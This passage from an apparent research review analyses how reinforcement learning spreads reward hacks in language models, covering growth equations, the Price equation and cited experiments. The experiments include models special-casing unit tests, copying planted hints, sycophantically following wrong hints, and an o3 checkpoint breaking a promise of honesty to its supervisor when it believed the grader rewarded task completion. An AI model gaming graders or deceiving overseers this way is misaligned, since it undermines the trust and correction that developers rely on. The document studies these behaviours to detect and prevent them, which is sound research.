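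Ding also trained small Transformers to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version of the network could not shift all its answers in the same direction, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. After Ding added a strong shared bias to this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse. Measurements of the network before RL were less successful at predicting collapse. The main predictor was right about the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. Some of the error arose because the coupling between problems changed during training.

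The thresholds in Ding's model do not apply to hacks that fool a fixed grader. In that model, an answer earns reward because it is popular, so the shared push starts only from a chance imbalance and stops growing once the policy is confident on the problems. With a fixed grader, a program that special-cases its tests passes them however rare it is. Larger groups delay collapse under majority voting, but with a fixed grader they make a group more likely to contain the hack. The effect of N, the number of problems, applies in both settings. Adding problems favors whatever they share, as in the earlier example of a hack with one logit for 1,000 prompts.

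### How much the results depend on separate logits

Geodesic notes that the toy model's exact dynamics depend on its softmax parameterization. Because every action has its own logit, suppressing failed honest attempts does not change the logit of correct ones. In a language model, a failed program and a correct one may share most of their text, so an update that makes the failed program less likely also makes the correct one less likely.

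A small change to the three-logit model shows how much this matters. Let hacks and correct answers both earn 1, and let κ be the fraction of each change to the failures' logit that carries over to the correct answers' logit. With a mean-only baseline, the hack then gains on correct answers when

κ > (a−p)/(a+p)

For a hack at 0.1% and correct answers at 10%, κ must exceed 0.98. On a single prompt, the more common answer therefore keeps its advantage unless correct and failed attempts overlap almost completely.

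The required overlap is much smaller when the hack works on many prompts. If M prompts share the hack's logit, as in the earlier example, the condition becomes

Mp > a − κ(a+p)

With 50 prompts, an overlap of about one half is enough for the same hack to gain.

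## Controlled training runs on language models

The designer of a toy policy chooses which behaviors share a logit, but in a language model this depends on the network's weights, and only training runs can show which equations fit best. The runs in this section use models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most control something that is unknown in a production run, such as the grader's error rates or the starting mix of behaviors.

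### Grader noise and the switch at J = 0

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. They were testing the prediction that accuracy rises when J (the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) is above zero and falls when J is below zero. They used groups of 8, no KL penalty, and five seeds per setting. Each run made 1,410 updates, or two passes over 10,239 problems. Accuracy on 594 other problems started at about 12.8%.

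Their equation also implies how fast the log-odds of a correct answer should change in each setting. The table compares the predicted and observed changes, both relative to the setting with a perfect grader. The predictions account for the group size of 8 and assume, unrealistically, that every problem starts with the same success rate.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy | Predicted relative speed | Observed relative change |
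|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −0.08 | −7.8 |

For positive J, the predictions are fairly close and rank the two graders with J = 0.3 correctly. Most answers are wrong at first, so a high false-positive rate adds more variance to the reward than a high false-negative rate does, and a larger standard deviation shrinks the advantages. Rad and colleagues connect the difference between the two graders to how fast errors vanish late in training, but by that argument the grader without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse.

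At J = −0.1, the equation correctly predicts that accuracy falls, but it greatly underestimates the drop. It predicts a final accuracy of about 12.3%, and the model ended at 0.16%. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit is responsible. As the model gets worse, more of its answers may run past the limit and score zero even when they would have been correct, which lowers J further. Shared weights may also contribute, because a single bad habit, such as a recurring syntax error, makes programs wrong on every problem, while a correct program has to fit its particular problem. The experiment tested only one negative value of J, so it cannot separate these explanations.

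The runs were also too short to test whether noise leaves the final outcome of training unchanged, as "rate, not fate" claims. Accuracy was rising at every positive J, but the noisier runs still had lower accuracy when training stopped.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Random errors give no type of wrong answer a lasting advantage. Moya and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the grader accepts every correct answer and every hack. Their growth condition, described earlier, determines when hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage together increase h, the share of hacks among passing answers.

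Whether the model also gets worse depends on the pass rate R, because correct answers make up R(1−h) of all answers. This product falls when

R · dh/dt > (1−h) · dR/dt

Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of passing answers that are correct drops from 80% to 60%. The model then gives correct answers 36% of the time, down from 40%, although its reward has gone up. Moya and colleagues prove that the smooth training path contains a period when reward rises and correctness falls if and only if the inequality holds at some moment.

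Small policies trained with exact gradients started with a pass rate of two thirds, and hacks initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the passing answers. Correctness fell throughout training when hacks started at 50%. It rose at first and then fell when they started at 30%, and rose until training ended when they started at 10%. A small neural network showed the same three patterns when results were averaged over ten seeds.

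The delayed decline in correctness follows from the ceiling on the pass rate, which started at two thirds and so could grow by at most half. In the run where hacks started at 30% of passing answers, correctness had to fall below its starting value once hacks exceeded 53% of them. With three separate logits, a hack at 30% would have lost share. It gained share here because the answers had a few features in common, so reinforcing one answer also changed the probability of others.

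### A planted hack in a small language model

Moya and colleagues tested a language model on a digit-replacement task. The model must apply a rule, such as replacing each 1 with 12 and each 2 with 21, to six digits and write out the resulting twelve. The grader checks only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint in which only the last two digits are correct, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

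Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failures. It was then trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and groups of 8 responses. The experiment was repeated with five seeds. The table shows the averages on test prompts.

| | Mixture with 20% failures | Mixture with 40% failures |
|---|---|---|
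| Pass rate, before → after | 80.5% → 98.8% | 69.5% → 99.4% |
| Correct answers, before → after | 31.2% → 0.5% | 30.5% → 2.2% |
| Hacks, before → after | 49.2% → 98.3% | 39.1% → 97.2% |
| Hacks among passing answers, after | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| The same share predicted by three separate logits | 76% | 72% |

The last row shows the noise-free prediction for when the pass rate reaches its observed final value. In that model, hacks gain share because they already made up more than half of the passing answers, but they stop well short of replacing the correct ones. In the actual runs, correct answers nearly disappeared.

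The most likely reason is sharing between prompts. Each run used at most 40 of the 608 training tasks, and the test tasks were separate from the training tasks, so almost all of the change must have come through shared weights. Copying a hint is the same behavior on every prompt, while a correct answer depends on the rule and the digits. The fine-tuning data probably also added leakage. Its failures were correct solutions with the last digit changed, so an update against a failure also penalized most of the text of a correct solution.

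This is good evidence that GRPO can spread a hack to new prompts within 320 rollouts. It is weak evidence about why the hack wins, because even the model with separate logits predicts that a hack with this head start will win. Comparing the two mixtures does not help much either because, as Moya and colleagues note, changing the fine-tuning data changes both the gradients and the starting frequencies.

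### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues used the same pair of behaviors to test a countermeasure. They prove that no correction based on the training record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers, because the record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. A penalty that limits how far the policy moves cannot guarantee this either. Their countermeasure needs audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct.

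The simple version estimates the direction in weight space that makes the audited hacks more likely and moves the weights the other way. This can also make correct answers less likely if they resemble the hacks. The projected version first removes the part of the correction that would change the pass rate, so to a first approximation, a correct answer replaces every hack it eliminates.

In the mixture with 40% failures, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2% with the projected version and to 98.4% with the simple one. The projected version improved faster, reaching 85% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 66% for the simple version. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2% with the projected version and required an average of 72 audits per run.

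A small number of audits was enough because the hack was common. If a hack makes up 0.1% of accepted answers, 72 random audits have only a 7% chance of catching it. The correction would then start to work only after the hack had spread and gained more influence on the update.

### Which solution style takes over

Fine-tuning on examples is one way to control the starting mix. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled it from the beginning by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Three of the datasets contain worked solutions in recognizable styles:

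- TinyGSM solves each problem with a Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 puts its code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 explains the solution in ordinary language.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, with 8 answers per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct result. Most of their runs used PPO, and they repeated the main comparisons for the smaller model with GRPO. The styles let them see whether the most common behavior or the best-rewarded one takes over.

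In one 150-million-parameter model, 62% of the answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% used the TinyGSM style. Within one pass over the problems, almost all answers used the TinyGSM style. Selection explains this, because when two competing styles have fixed accuracies, the more accurate one gains in log-odds whatever its starting share.

A second model had seen twice as many copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Its starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was again more accurate, yet OpenMathInstruct1 took over and the final accuracy was lower. In both cases, the same dataset took over under GRPO as under PPO, and in the second, accuracy under GRPO collapsed and did not recover.

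Fixed accuracies cannot explain the second result, but a style can improve with training, and the extra copies may have made the OpenMathInstruct1 solutions easier to improve. The competition would then resemble the one between reward-seeking and local skills in the simulations described earlier, where a behavior can take over by improving faster. Results from the 1-billion-parameter model also support this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on all three datasets, ordinary language had the smallest share at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM, but it still took over, and the larger model finished with higher accuracy than the smaller one.

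Early trends also did not always predict which style would win. In a GRPO run on the smaller model with all three styles, ordinary language seemed about to win before the model switched to TinyGSM, and accuracy dropped during the switch.

A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some ordinary-language answers under PPO but not under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues think the results differ because their PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code adds it to the loss separately.

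### Rare correct proofs

The styles in those runs were all fairly common. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied rare answers using mathematical proofs written in Lean. Lean checks every step by computer, so any proof that passes is correct and hacks are not a concern. The theory predicts that GRPO favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers.

One study used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already fine-tuned to write proofs, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each. The trained model solved more new theorems than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer with several hundred. Extra attempts help mainly on theorems that the model rarely solves, so this result suggested that training had done little to reinforce rare proofs.

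He and colleagues took the first 800 theorems in the run and ranked each theorem's attempts by their probability under the original model. They then checked whether the final model gave each correct proof a higher probability than before. The more probable a correct proof was originally, the more often its probability rose, and the least probable correct proofs almost never gained.

He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer is the cause, because nothing in GRPO's objective explicitly favors common answers. Updates on *other* theorems are another possible cause, given the design of the run. The model practiced each theorem only once, and the first 800 theorems fill only the first 50 of 600 batches, so most of the later change in a proof's probability came from these updates. They would make proof styles that work often across the dataset more likely and unusual ones less likely. If so,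 a rare answer can become less likely even after the trainer has sampled and rewarded it.

One remedy they tried, the "unlikeliness reward", reduces the reward for common proofs, so that the most probable correct proof in a group earns about 0.75 and the least probable almost 1. The other is to take more gradient steps on each batch. Common proofs then reach the clipping limit first, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones. The table shows how many training theorems each version solved during its run.

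| Training method | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Three passes over each batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two passes | 8,065 |

The modified versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the losses at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original model. He and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

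With the unlikeliness reward, training became more likely to reinforce rare correct proofs than common ones. This is useful when Lean checks the proofs. With unit tests that a program can fool, a rare hack would receive nearly the full reward, while common legitimate solutions would receive less.

### Group size and reweighting

Plyusov and colleagues varied the group size when training Qwen2.5-7B on 39,202 math problems without a KL penalty, and tested it on six math benchmarks. Their formula, given earlier, implies that groups of intermediate size most often produce an update that misses a rare correct answer.

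They also tracked a fixed set of rare correct answers. Before training, they sampled 800 answers to each of 256 problems from the original model and kept the 1% of correct answers with the lowest per-token probability under that model, 1,263 in all. The last column shows the fraction of that per-token probability left after training, as a geometric mean.

| Group size | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Per-token probability of rare correct answers, relative to the original model |
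|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% | 70.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 83% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 64% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 51% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 52% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 59% |
| 8, reweighted | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63% |

First-attempt accuracy rises steadily with group size, while success within 256 attempts is lowest at a group size of 8. This agrees with the formula, but only qualitatively. Larger groups also used more rollouts per problem, so the runs differed in total sampling as well as group size.

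The last column can easily make the change look larger than it is. Halving the probability of every token makes one exact long answer astronomically less likely, but the model may still use the same hack in different words. The probability of one wording is therefore a poor measure of how common the hack is.

The reweighted version, F-GRPO, gives less weight to problems the model already solves by multiplying all the advantages in a group by (1 − share of passing answers)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group of 8 with one pass keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven passes keeps 35%. With groups of 8, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also improved results in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 3.9 percentage points on average.

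Much of that gain may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues kept standard GRPO but lowered the learning rate by 32%, to match the average size of the reweighted updates, success within 256 attempts reached 69.2%, a gain of 5.1 points compared with 6.2 for reweighting. At a lower learning rate, the policy changes less over the same number of updates, so it would have kept more of its original variety. Reweighting had a clearer benefit on tests outside mathematics, where it reached 63.3%, compared with 57.9% for the lower learning rate and 55.9% for standard GRPO. The unlikeliness reward, which they tested in the same setup, reached 69.1% on math and 61.7% on the other tests.

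Another experiment shows that rare answers can suffer without competition from other correct answers. Plyusov and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, and accepted only one path for each maze. Under standard GRPO, success over many attempts still often fell early in training before recovering. No second correct path could have taken the lost probability, so updates on some mazes must have hurt performance on others. Reweighting with γ = 0.5 raised final first-attempt accuracy at every group size from 4 to 128, for example from 72.2% to 83.4% with groups of 8.

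The reweighting keeps nearly full weight on problems that few attempts pass, which are also the problems where a hack has the largest selective advantage.

### The missing early part of the curve

None of these runs follows a hack from its first appearance. Moya and colleagues came closest with the digit task, measuring the policy after 0, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. But their hack already made up 39% or 49% of all answers at the start, and each measurement used only 32 answers per run. A hack that appears in 0.1% of answers would be absent from a sample that small 97% of the time.

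The late part of a growth curve says very little about the early part. In the runs that started at 39%, the hack's log-odds rose by about 4 in 20 rounds. Each of the three growth equations can be fitted to that start and end, and then used to estimate how long the same hack would have needed from 0.1%:

| Growth equation | Estimated takeover time from 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 35 rounds |
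| Softmax, standard GRPO, hack as the only way to pass | 100 rounds |
| Softmax, mean-only baseline | 465 rounds |

These estimates leave out sampling noise and the cap on advantages in small groups, which would slow the second case further. A useful test would have to start with a rare hack and sample enough answers to measure its first few doublings, when the equations' predictions differ most.

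A planted hack also spreads unusually easily. Fine-tuning taught the model one uniform trick, and every prompt included a hint to copy. A hack that a model discovers by itself may work on only some problems and take a different form on each, so an update on one problem would reinforce it less on the others. Moya and colleagues cite an example of a discovered hack from Helff and colleagues (2026), who used tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labeled examples. After reinforcement learning, models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule, and the grader accepted these answers.

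A hack could spread faster or slower in a larger model. A larger model solves more problems without hacking, so a hack has less reward to gain, but it may also be better at identifying other problems where the same hack works. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same data, and the two sizes ended up with different solution styles, so the style that takes over in a small model may not take over in a large one.

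## Trait accounting: measuring which training pressures change a behavior's frequency

The growth equations predict how a behavior's frequency changes over time, given assumptions about the policy. The Price equation calculates how much each update in an actual training run changed that frequency. George Price published it in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection, and Soubki and colleagues derive it for language model training.

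### The Price equation for one update

Give every pair of a prompt x and an answer y a trait score s, for example 1 if the answer special-cases the tests and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the policy's average score on a fixed set of prompts. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability:

ω = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

These factors average 1 over the old policy's answers. If the update also changes the score of a given answer by Δs, the trait level changes by

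ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

where E is an average over the old policy's answers. The second step uses the fact that E[ω] = 1, which makes E[ωs] − E[s] the covariance of ω and s.

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the update favors answers with high trait scores. The other term, transmission, measures how the update changes the trait score of the same text. It is zero for any trait defined on outputs, since whether a program is special-cased, for example, doesn't depend on the weights that produced it. It can be nonzero for a trait defined on the network's internal activations, because the same text can produce different activations after an update.

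For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't show, T is the frequency p, and the selection term is p times (average factor for answers with the behavior − 1). If a hack has a frequency of 0.1% and an update makes hacks 5% more likely on average, the selection term is 0.00005 and the frequency rises to 0.105%.

### A four-answer example

Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt, and the trait is length. The policy gives a long answer 77% of the time. Long answers are correct 78% of the time and short ones 87%, so the covariance between length and reward is −0.016. The last two columns show the factor ω under two update rules.

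| Answer | Share before | ω, replicator step | ω, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 60% | 1.10 | 1.061 |
| Short, correct | 20% | 1.10 | 0.980 |
| Long, wrong | 17% | 0.60 | 0.822 |
| Short, wrong | 3% | 0.60 | 0.919 |

The replicator step treats equally rewarded answers alike. The average of ωs is 0.60 × 1.10 + 0.17 × 0.60 = 0.762. Subtracting the old level of 0.77 gives a covariance of −0.008, so long answers become slightly less common.

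In the softmax column, each answer has its own logit, the learning rate is 1 and the baseline is mean-only. The average of ωs is now about 0.776, and long answers become *more* common, by about 0.6 percentage points. The long correct answer is three times as common as the short correct one, so its logit rises three times as much. The short correct answer loses share even though it earns the full reward.

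The Price equation holds in both columns. What differs is the relationship between ω and the reward.

### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for changes in a trait that the reward function does not explicitly target. They first tested the equation on a policy small enough to enumerate, with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt, each with its own logit. Each action's quality was random and determined how often it earned a reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward but correlated with quality.

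This policy was trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates, using 64 prompts per update and groups of 8. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The covariances added up to the observed change, as they must when every probability can be calculated exactly.

In a table like this, correlation with quality also limits how common a hitchhiking trait can become, while a hack that causes the reward has no such limit. Suppose 10% of actions have the trait and its underlying score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If training settled on the best of the 16 actions for every prompt, only about a third of the chosen actions would have the trait.

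The second test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D." Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run made 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. They ran every condition with three seeds.

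The model answered 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. Its sycophancy score is how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer.

| Accuracy of training hints | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

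With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying beats guessing only when hints are right more often than that. At 75%, a model that always copies earns an average reward of 0.75 without doing any arithmetic, while a model that calculates can earn up to 1 but must first learn to calculate reliably. The model can learn this, since the control runs reached 99% accuracy on questions without hints. Seeds probably diverged because early luck determined whether copying or calculating improved first, much as it did in Geodesic's simulations.

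However, copying an accurate hint directly produces the rewarded answer, so it is a poor example of hitchhiking in the biological sense. It is closer to a shortcut that works on most training questions and fails on the test questions.

The covariances accounted well for the changes in sycophancy. In every condition, their sum over the run, averaged over seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change.

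In a third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on grade-school math. They trained only the layers above the one they measured to keep the transmission term at zero. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, though accuracy kept improving afterward. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of a feature's change but not its duration.

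### Why an identity is not a forecast

Calculating ω requires the model's weights from after the update, so the Price equation can only explain a change that has already happened. In the hint experiment, all three seeds within each condition started from the same model, so any forecast based on that model alone would have been the same for all three. But at 50%, 75% and 90%, outcomes differed between seeds.

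The equation also can't be used to choose among the three earlier growth equations, because they all fit the same past growth even though they predict different takeover times. Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting and note that a forecast would need a "closure", an additional rule for how the policy and the trait develop. The growth equations are closures, and so are Reflection AI's forecasts for its Beam model.

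Growth is also harder to estimate for rare behaviors. Soubki and colleagues estimated each covariance from 1,024 answers per version of the hint. A hack with a frequency of 0.1% would appear in about one of those answers, so its estimated growth would depend on that answer.

The four-answer example shows how the covariance between trait and reward, measured before training, can fail to predict the direction of a trait's change. That prediction relies on an obvious closure, the assumption that the update favors answers in proportion to their reward. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) reports the same failure in real training, using GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B in three settings. In all three, longer answers to the same prompt earned slightly *less* reward on average before training.

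| Setting | Covariance of log length and reward | Change in length under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems, thinking switched off | −0.0042 | From 585 to 964 tokens by update 10 |
| Logic puzzles | −0.0026 and −0.0056 | 3.2 times as long |
| Math problems, direct answers of at most 32 tokens | −0.0070 and −0.0063 | From 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by update 5 |

Where the table gives two covariances, each comes from a separate half of the prompts. The covariance had the right sign only in the last setting.

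Lin and colleagues explain this with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small step in a direction of weight space changes the probabilities of the model's answers. The covariance of length and reward is a sum of contributions from different directions, plus a remainder that doesn't correspond to any direction. The policy gradient multiplies each direction's contribution by its Fisher information. Suppose one direction contributes +0.002 and has a Fisher information of 50, while the others together contribute −0.006 and have a Fisher information of 1. The covariance is then −0.004, but the predicted change in length is 50 × 0.002 − 0.006 = +0.094.

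This weighted sum predicted the correct sign in all three settings. On the math problems with thinking switched off, 95% of the predicted lengthening came from a single direction. Moving the original weights along it, with no further training, made answers 4.2 times as long and raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. So the model already tended to write longer solutions, and GRPO amplified that tendency.

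The prediction assumes plain gradient ascent. When Lin and colleagues replayed the first real update, with AdamW and rounded weights, it shortened answers slightly overall. The lengthening built up over later updates, because steps along the sensitive directions added up while steps along other directions tended not to. The method predicts the direction of the change early in a run, but is little help in predicting its speed.

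### Separating the pressures behind a change

Different combinations of pressures can produce the same selection term. In the softmax version of the four-answer example, the share of long answers rises by about 0.6 points, and this change has four parts. To first order, reinforcing the long correct answer adds 1.7 points, about three times the net change. Reinforcing the short correct answer subtracts 0.6, penalizing the long wrong answer subtracts 0.5, and penalizing the short wrong answer adds 0.1.

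On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research published Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers have mostly debated this question with qualitative arguments. TSD is meant to let developers act on the pressure that produces a misaligned trait. Teun van der Weij led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they verified the framework on several RL pipelines.

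It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training environments should favor strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward. For example, if a run of 10,000 updates is split evenly across 10 environments, the skills specific to each environment get 1,000 updates of practice. With 1,000 environments, they get only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

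At fixed compute, then, adding environments slows the general strategy's local competitors without speeding up the general strategy itself. In the earlier calculation based on *Physics of RL*, each additional environment also brought additional training. Compared with that calculation, dividing a fixed number of updates among N environments slows both kinds of strategy by a factor of N. The general strategy keeps its relative advantage, but a short run may end before it has taken over.

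The argument applies to honest strategies too, such as rereading the instructions before answering. It holds only in environments where the strategy works. Special-casing spreads across tasks graded by unit tests, but essays or proofs added to the training mix have no unit tests to exploit.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) uses examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking when it considers special-casing the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and writes an honest solution instead. A simple game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of a grader.

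This makes reward-seeking hard to fit into the Price equation. The honest solution in the first example could be identical to one from a model that never thought about grading, so a score based only on the answer can't distinguish the two. Counting mentions of graders in the model's reasoning helps only partly, since a model can act on a belief without stating it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They fine-tune two copies of the model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, for instance, the grader rewards list comprehensions while users prefer "for" loops, and the other set reverses these preferences. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction each believes the grader rewards, the stronger the reward-seeking. Putting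 the same information in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

They applied this to several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's preference for the grader's coding style over that of users or developers, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

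| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A model that had become better at absorbing documents in general would also show larger differences. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues used documents in which two authorities other than the grader disagreed. The differences these documents produced stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the increase was mostly specific to graders. The promise test is harder to interpret than the coding tests. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they drew the model's attention to honesty in general.

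Training on hacks also increased reward-seeking. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, while a version that had learned to hack rewards shifted an average of 86 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, LessWrong, December 4, 2026) reports that the o3 result did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This counts against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least for models trained like Olmo 3.

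Both results can be right. TSD's prediction would explain them if o3 had trained on more varied environments, but the models also differ in size, amount of reinforcement learning and probably knowledge of graders. With one run of each, nobody can tell which difference mattered. A direct test would be to train the same starting model several times for the same number of updates, varying only the number of environments.

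### Forecasting the response to a reward-model edit

Forecasting how *changing the reward* would change a behavior is easier than forecasting the behavior itself, because the forecast concerns only the difference between two runs that start from the same policy. Whatever happens in both runs cancels out.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, studied this for reward models, networks that learn from preference data to score answers. Reward models often overvalue long answers with many headers and lists, so developers edit them and usually find out whether an edit worked only after another training run. If f is a feature of an answer, such as its number of headers, and Δr is the edited model's score minus the old one's, the forecast is

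change in the average of f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. This is the selection term of the Price equation with reward in place of ω, and κ converts reward into reweighting. Early in training, κ is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. In the four-answer example, an edit that subtracts 0.2 points from long answers gives a covariance of −0.2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ −0.035. Calculating the covariance requires only samples from the current policy and both reward models' scores for them.

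Wang and colleagues built eight edited reward models that raised or lowered the value of headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. A ninth, a placebo, kept the old values. They trained six starting policies against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 updates each, using the leave-one-out baseline and groups of 8. They fixed the forecasts before the first run.

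Under a rule set in advance, the analysis excluded two of the edits because they made answers so long that many hit the length limit. The other six edits and four features give 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 signs were correct at the end of training. The covariances explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length. A simpler forecast, which used only the edit's effect on the value of each listed feature, explained 50%. It did worse mainly because the edits also changed how the reward model scored length, which was not on the list.

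The 82% somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because Wang and colleagues fitted κ to the results. They predicted the direction and relative size of the changes in advance, but not their overall scale. In a stricter test, they kept the same κ for three real upgrades of the reward model, and the forecasts explained 66%. The forecast also held under GRPO.

The kind of edit probably explains why covariance with reward succeeded here but gave the wrong sign for answer length in two of three settings. If an edit directly raises the value of headers, the change in reward and the number of headers should vary together in most directions of weight space, so it matters less how strongly the policy gradient weights each direction.

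Changing β, the strength of the KL penalty, did not affect the response at first, which fits the idea that κ is the learning rate times the number of updates. In theory, the response should then level off at a κ of 1/β, or 200 for the usual β of 0.005. It leveled off at about half that value, as if an additional, hidden penalty were limiting the policy.

Wang and colleagues also tried to forecast whether an edit would reduce overoptimization. They define "rent" as the score from the original reward model minus the average score from two stronger ones. Over the first 30 updates, the covariance of rent with Δr ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By update 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed under both the leave-one-out baseline and GRPO, while the real upgrades kept their order. When they recalculated the covariance partway through a run, they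 found that the incentive after a price cut could grow or change sign as the policy changed.

The rarest feature in these experiments, a list of external resources, appeared in 3% of answers, so none was as rare as a hack that starts at one attempt in a thousand. Such a hack would appear about three times in the 3,200 samples used for each forecast. The formula is also less informative for such a hack, because a forecast that keeps the hack's covariance with a reward change of 1 fixed at its initial value, about 0.001, predicts linear growth and misses the acceleration that all three growth equations predict.

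## Records from production training

Reflection AI tested a closure of this kind while training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. The company first used reinforcement learning to train two specialists, an agentic expert for coding and other multi-step tasks and an alignment expert for conversation and safety. It then trained the final model to reproduce the token probabilities of both. The forecasts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* concern the alignment expert.

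### The Beam equation

The report gives the growth of a behavior's log-odds L as

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1−π)

| Symbol | Term used here | How Reflection AI obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| π | Frequency, p | Measured before reinforcement learning, from a few dozen scored groups |
| g | Selective advantage, g | Measured on the same groups |
| κη | Learning rate in the growth equations, η | Fitted once, on one completed run, then reused |
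| t | Number of updates | Counted |

This is the softmax equation derived earlier for a hack that competes with everything else the model does, apart from a factor of 2 for separate logits. Reflection AI, however, calls it "replicator-type". Rarer behaviors therefore grow more slowly under this equation. With g held constant, a behavior that starts at 10% reaches 50% after 6.6/(κηg) updates, and one that starts at 1% takes 54/(κηg).

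### Forecasting the reward

Reflection AI also derived an equation for the average reward R:

dR/dt = κησ_R

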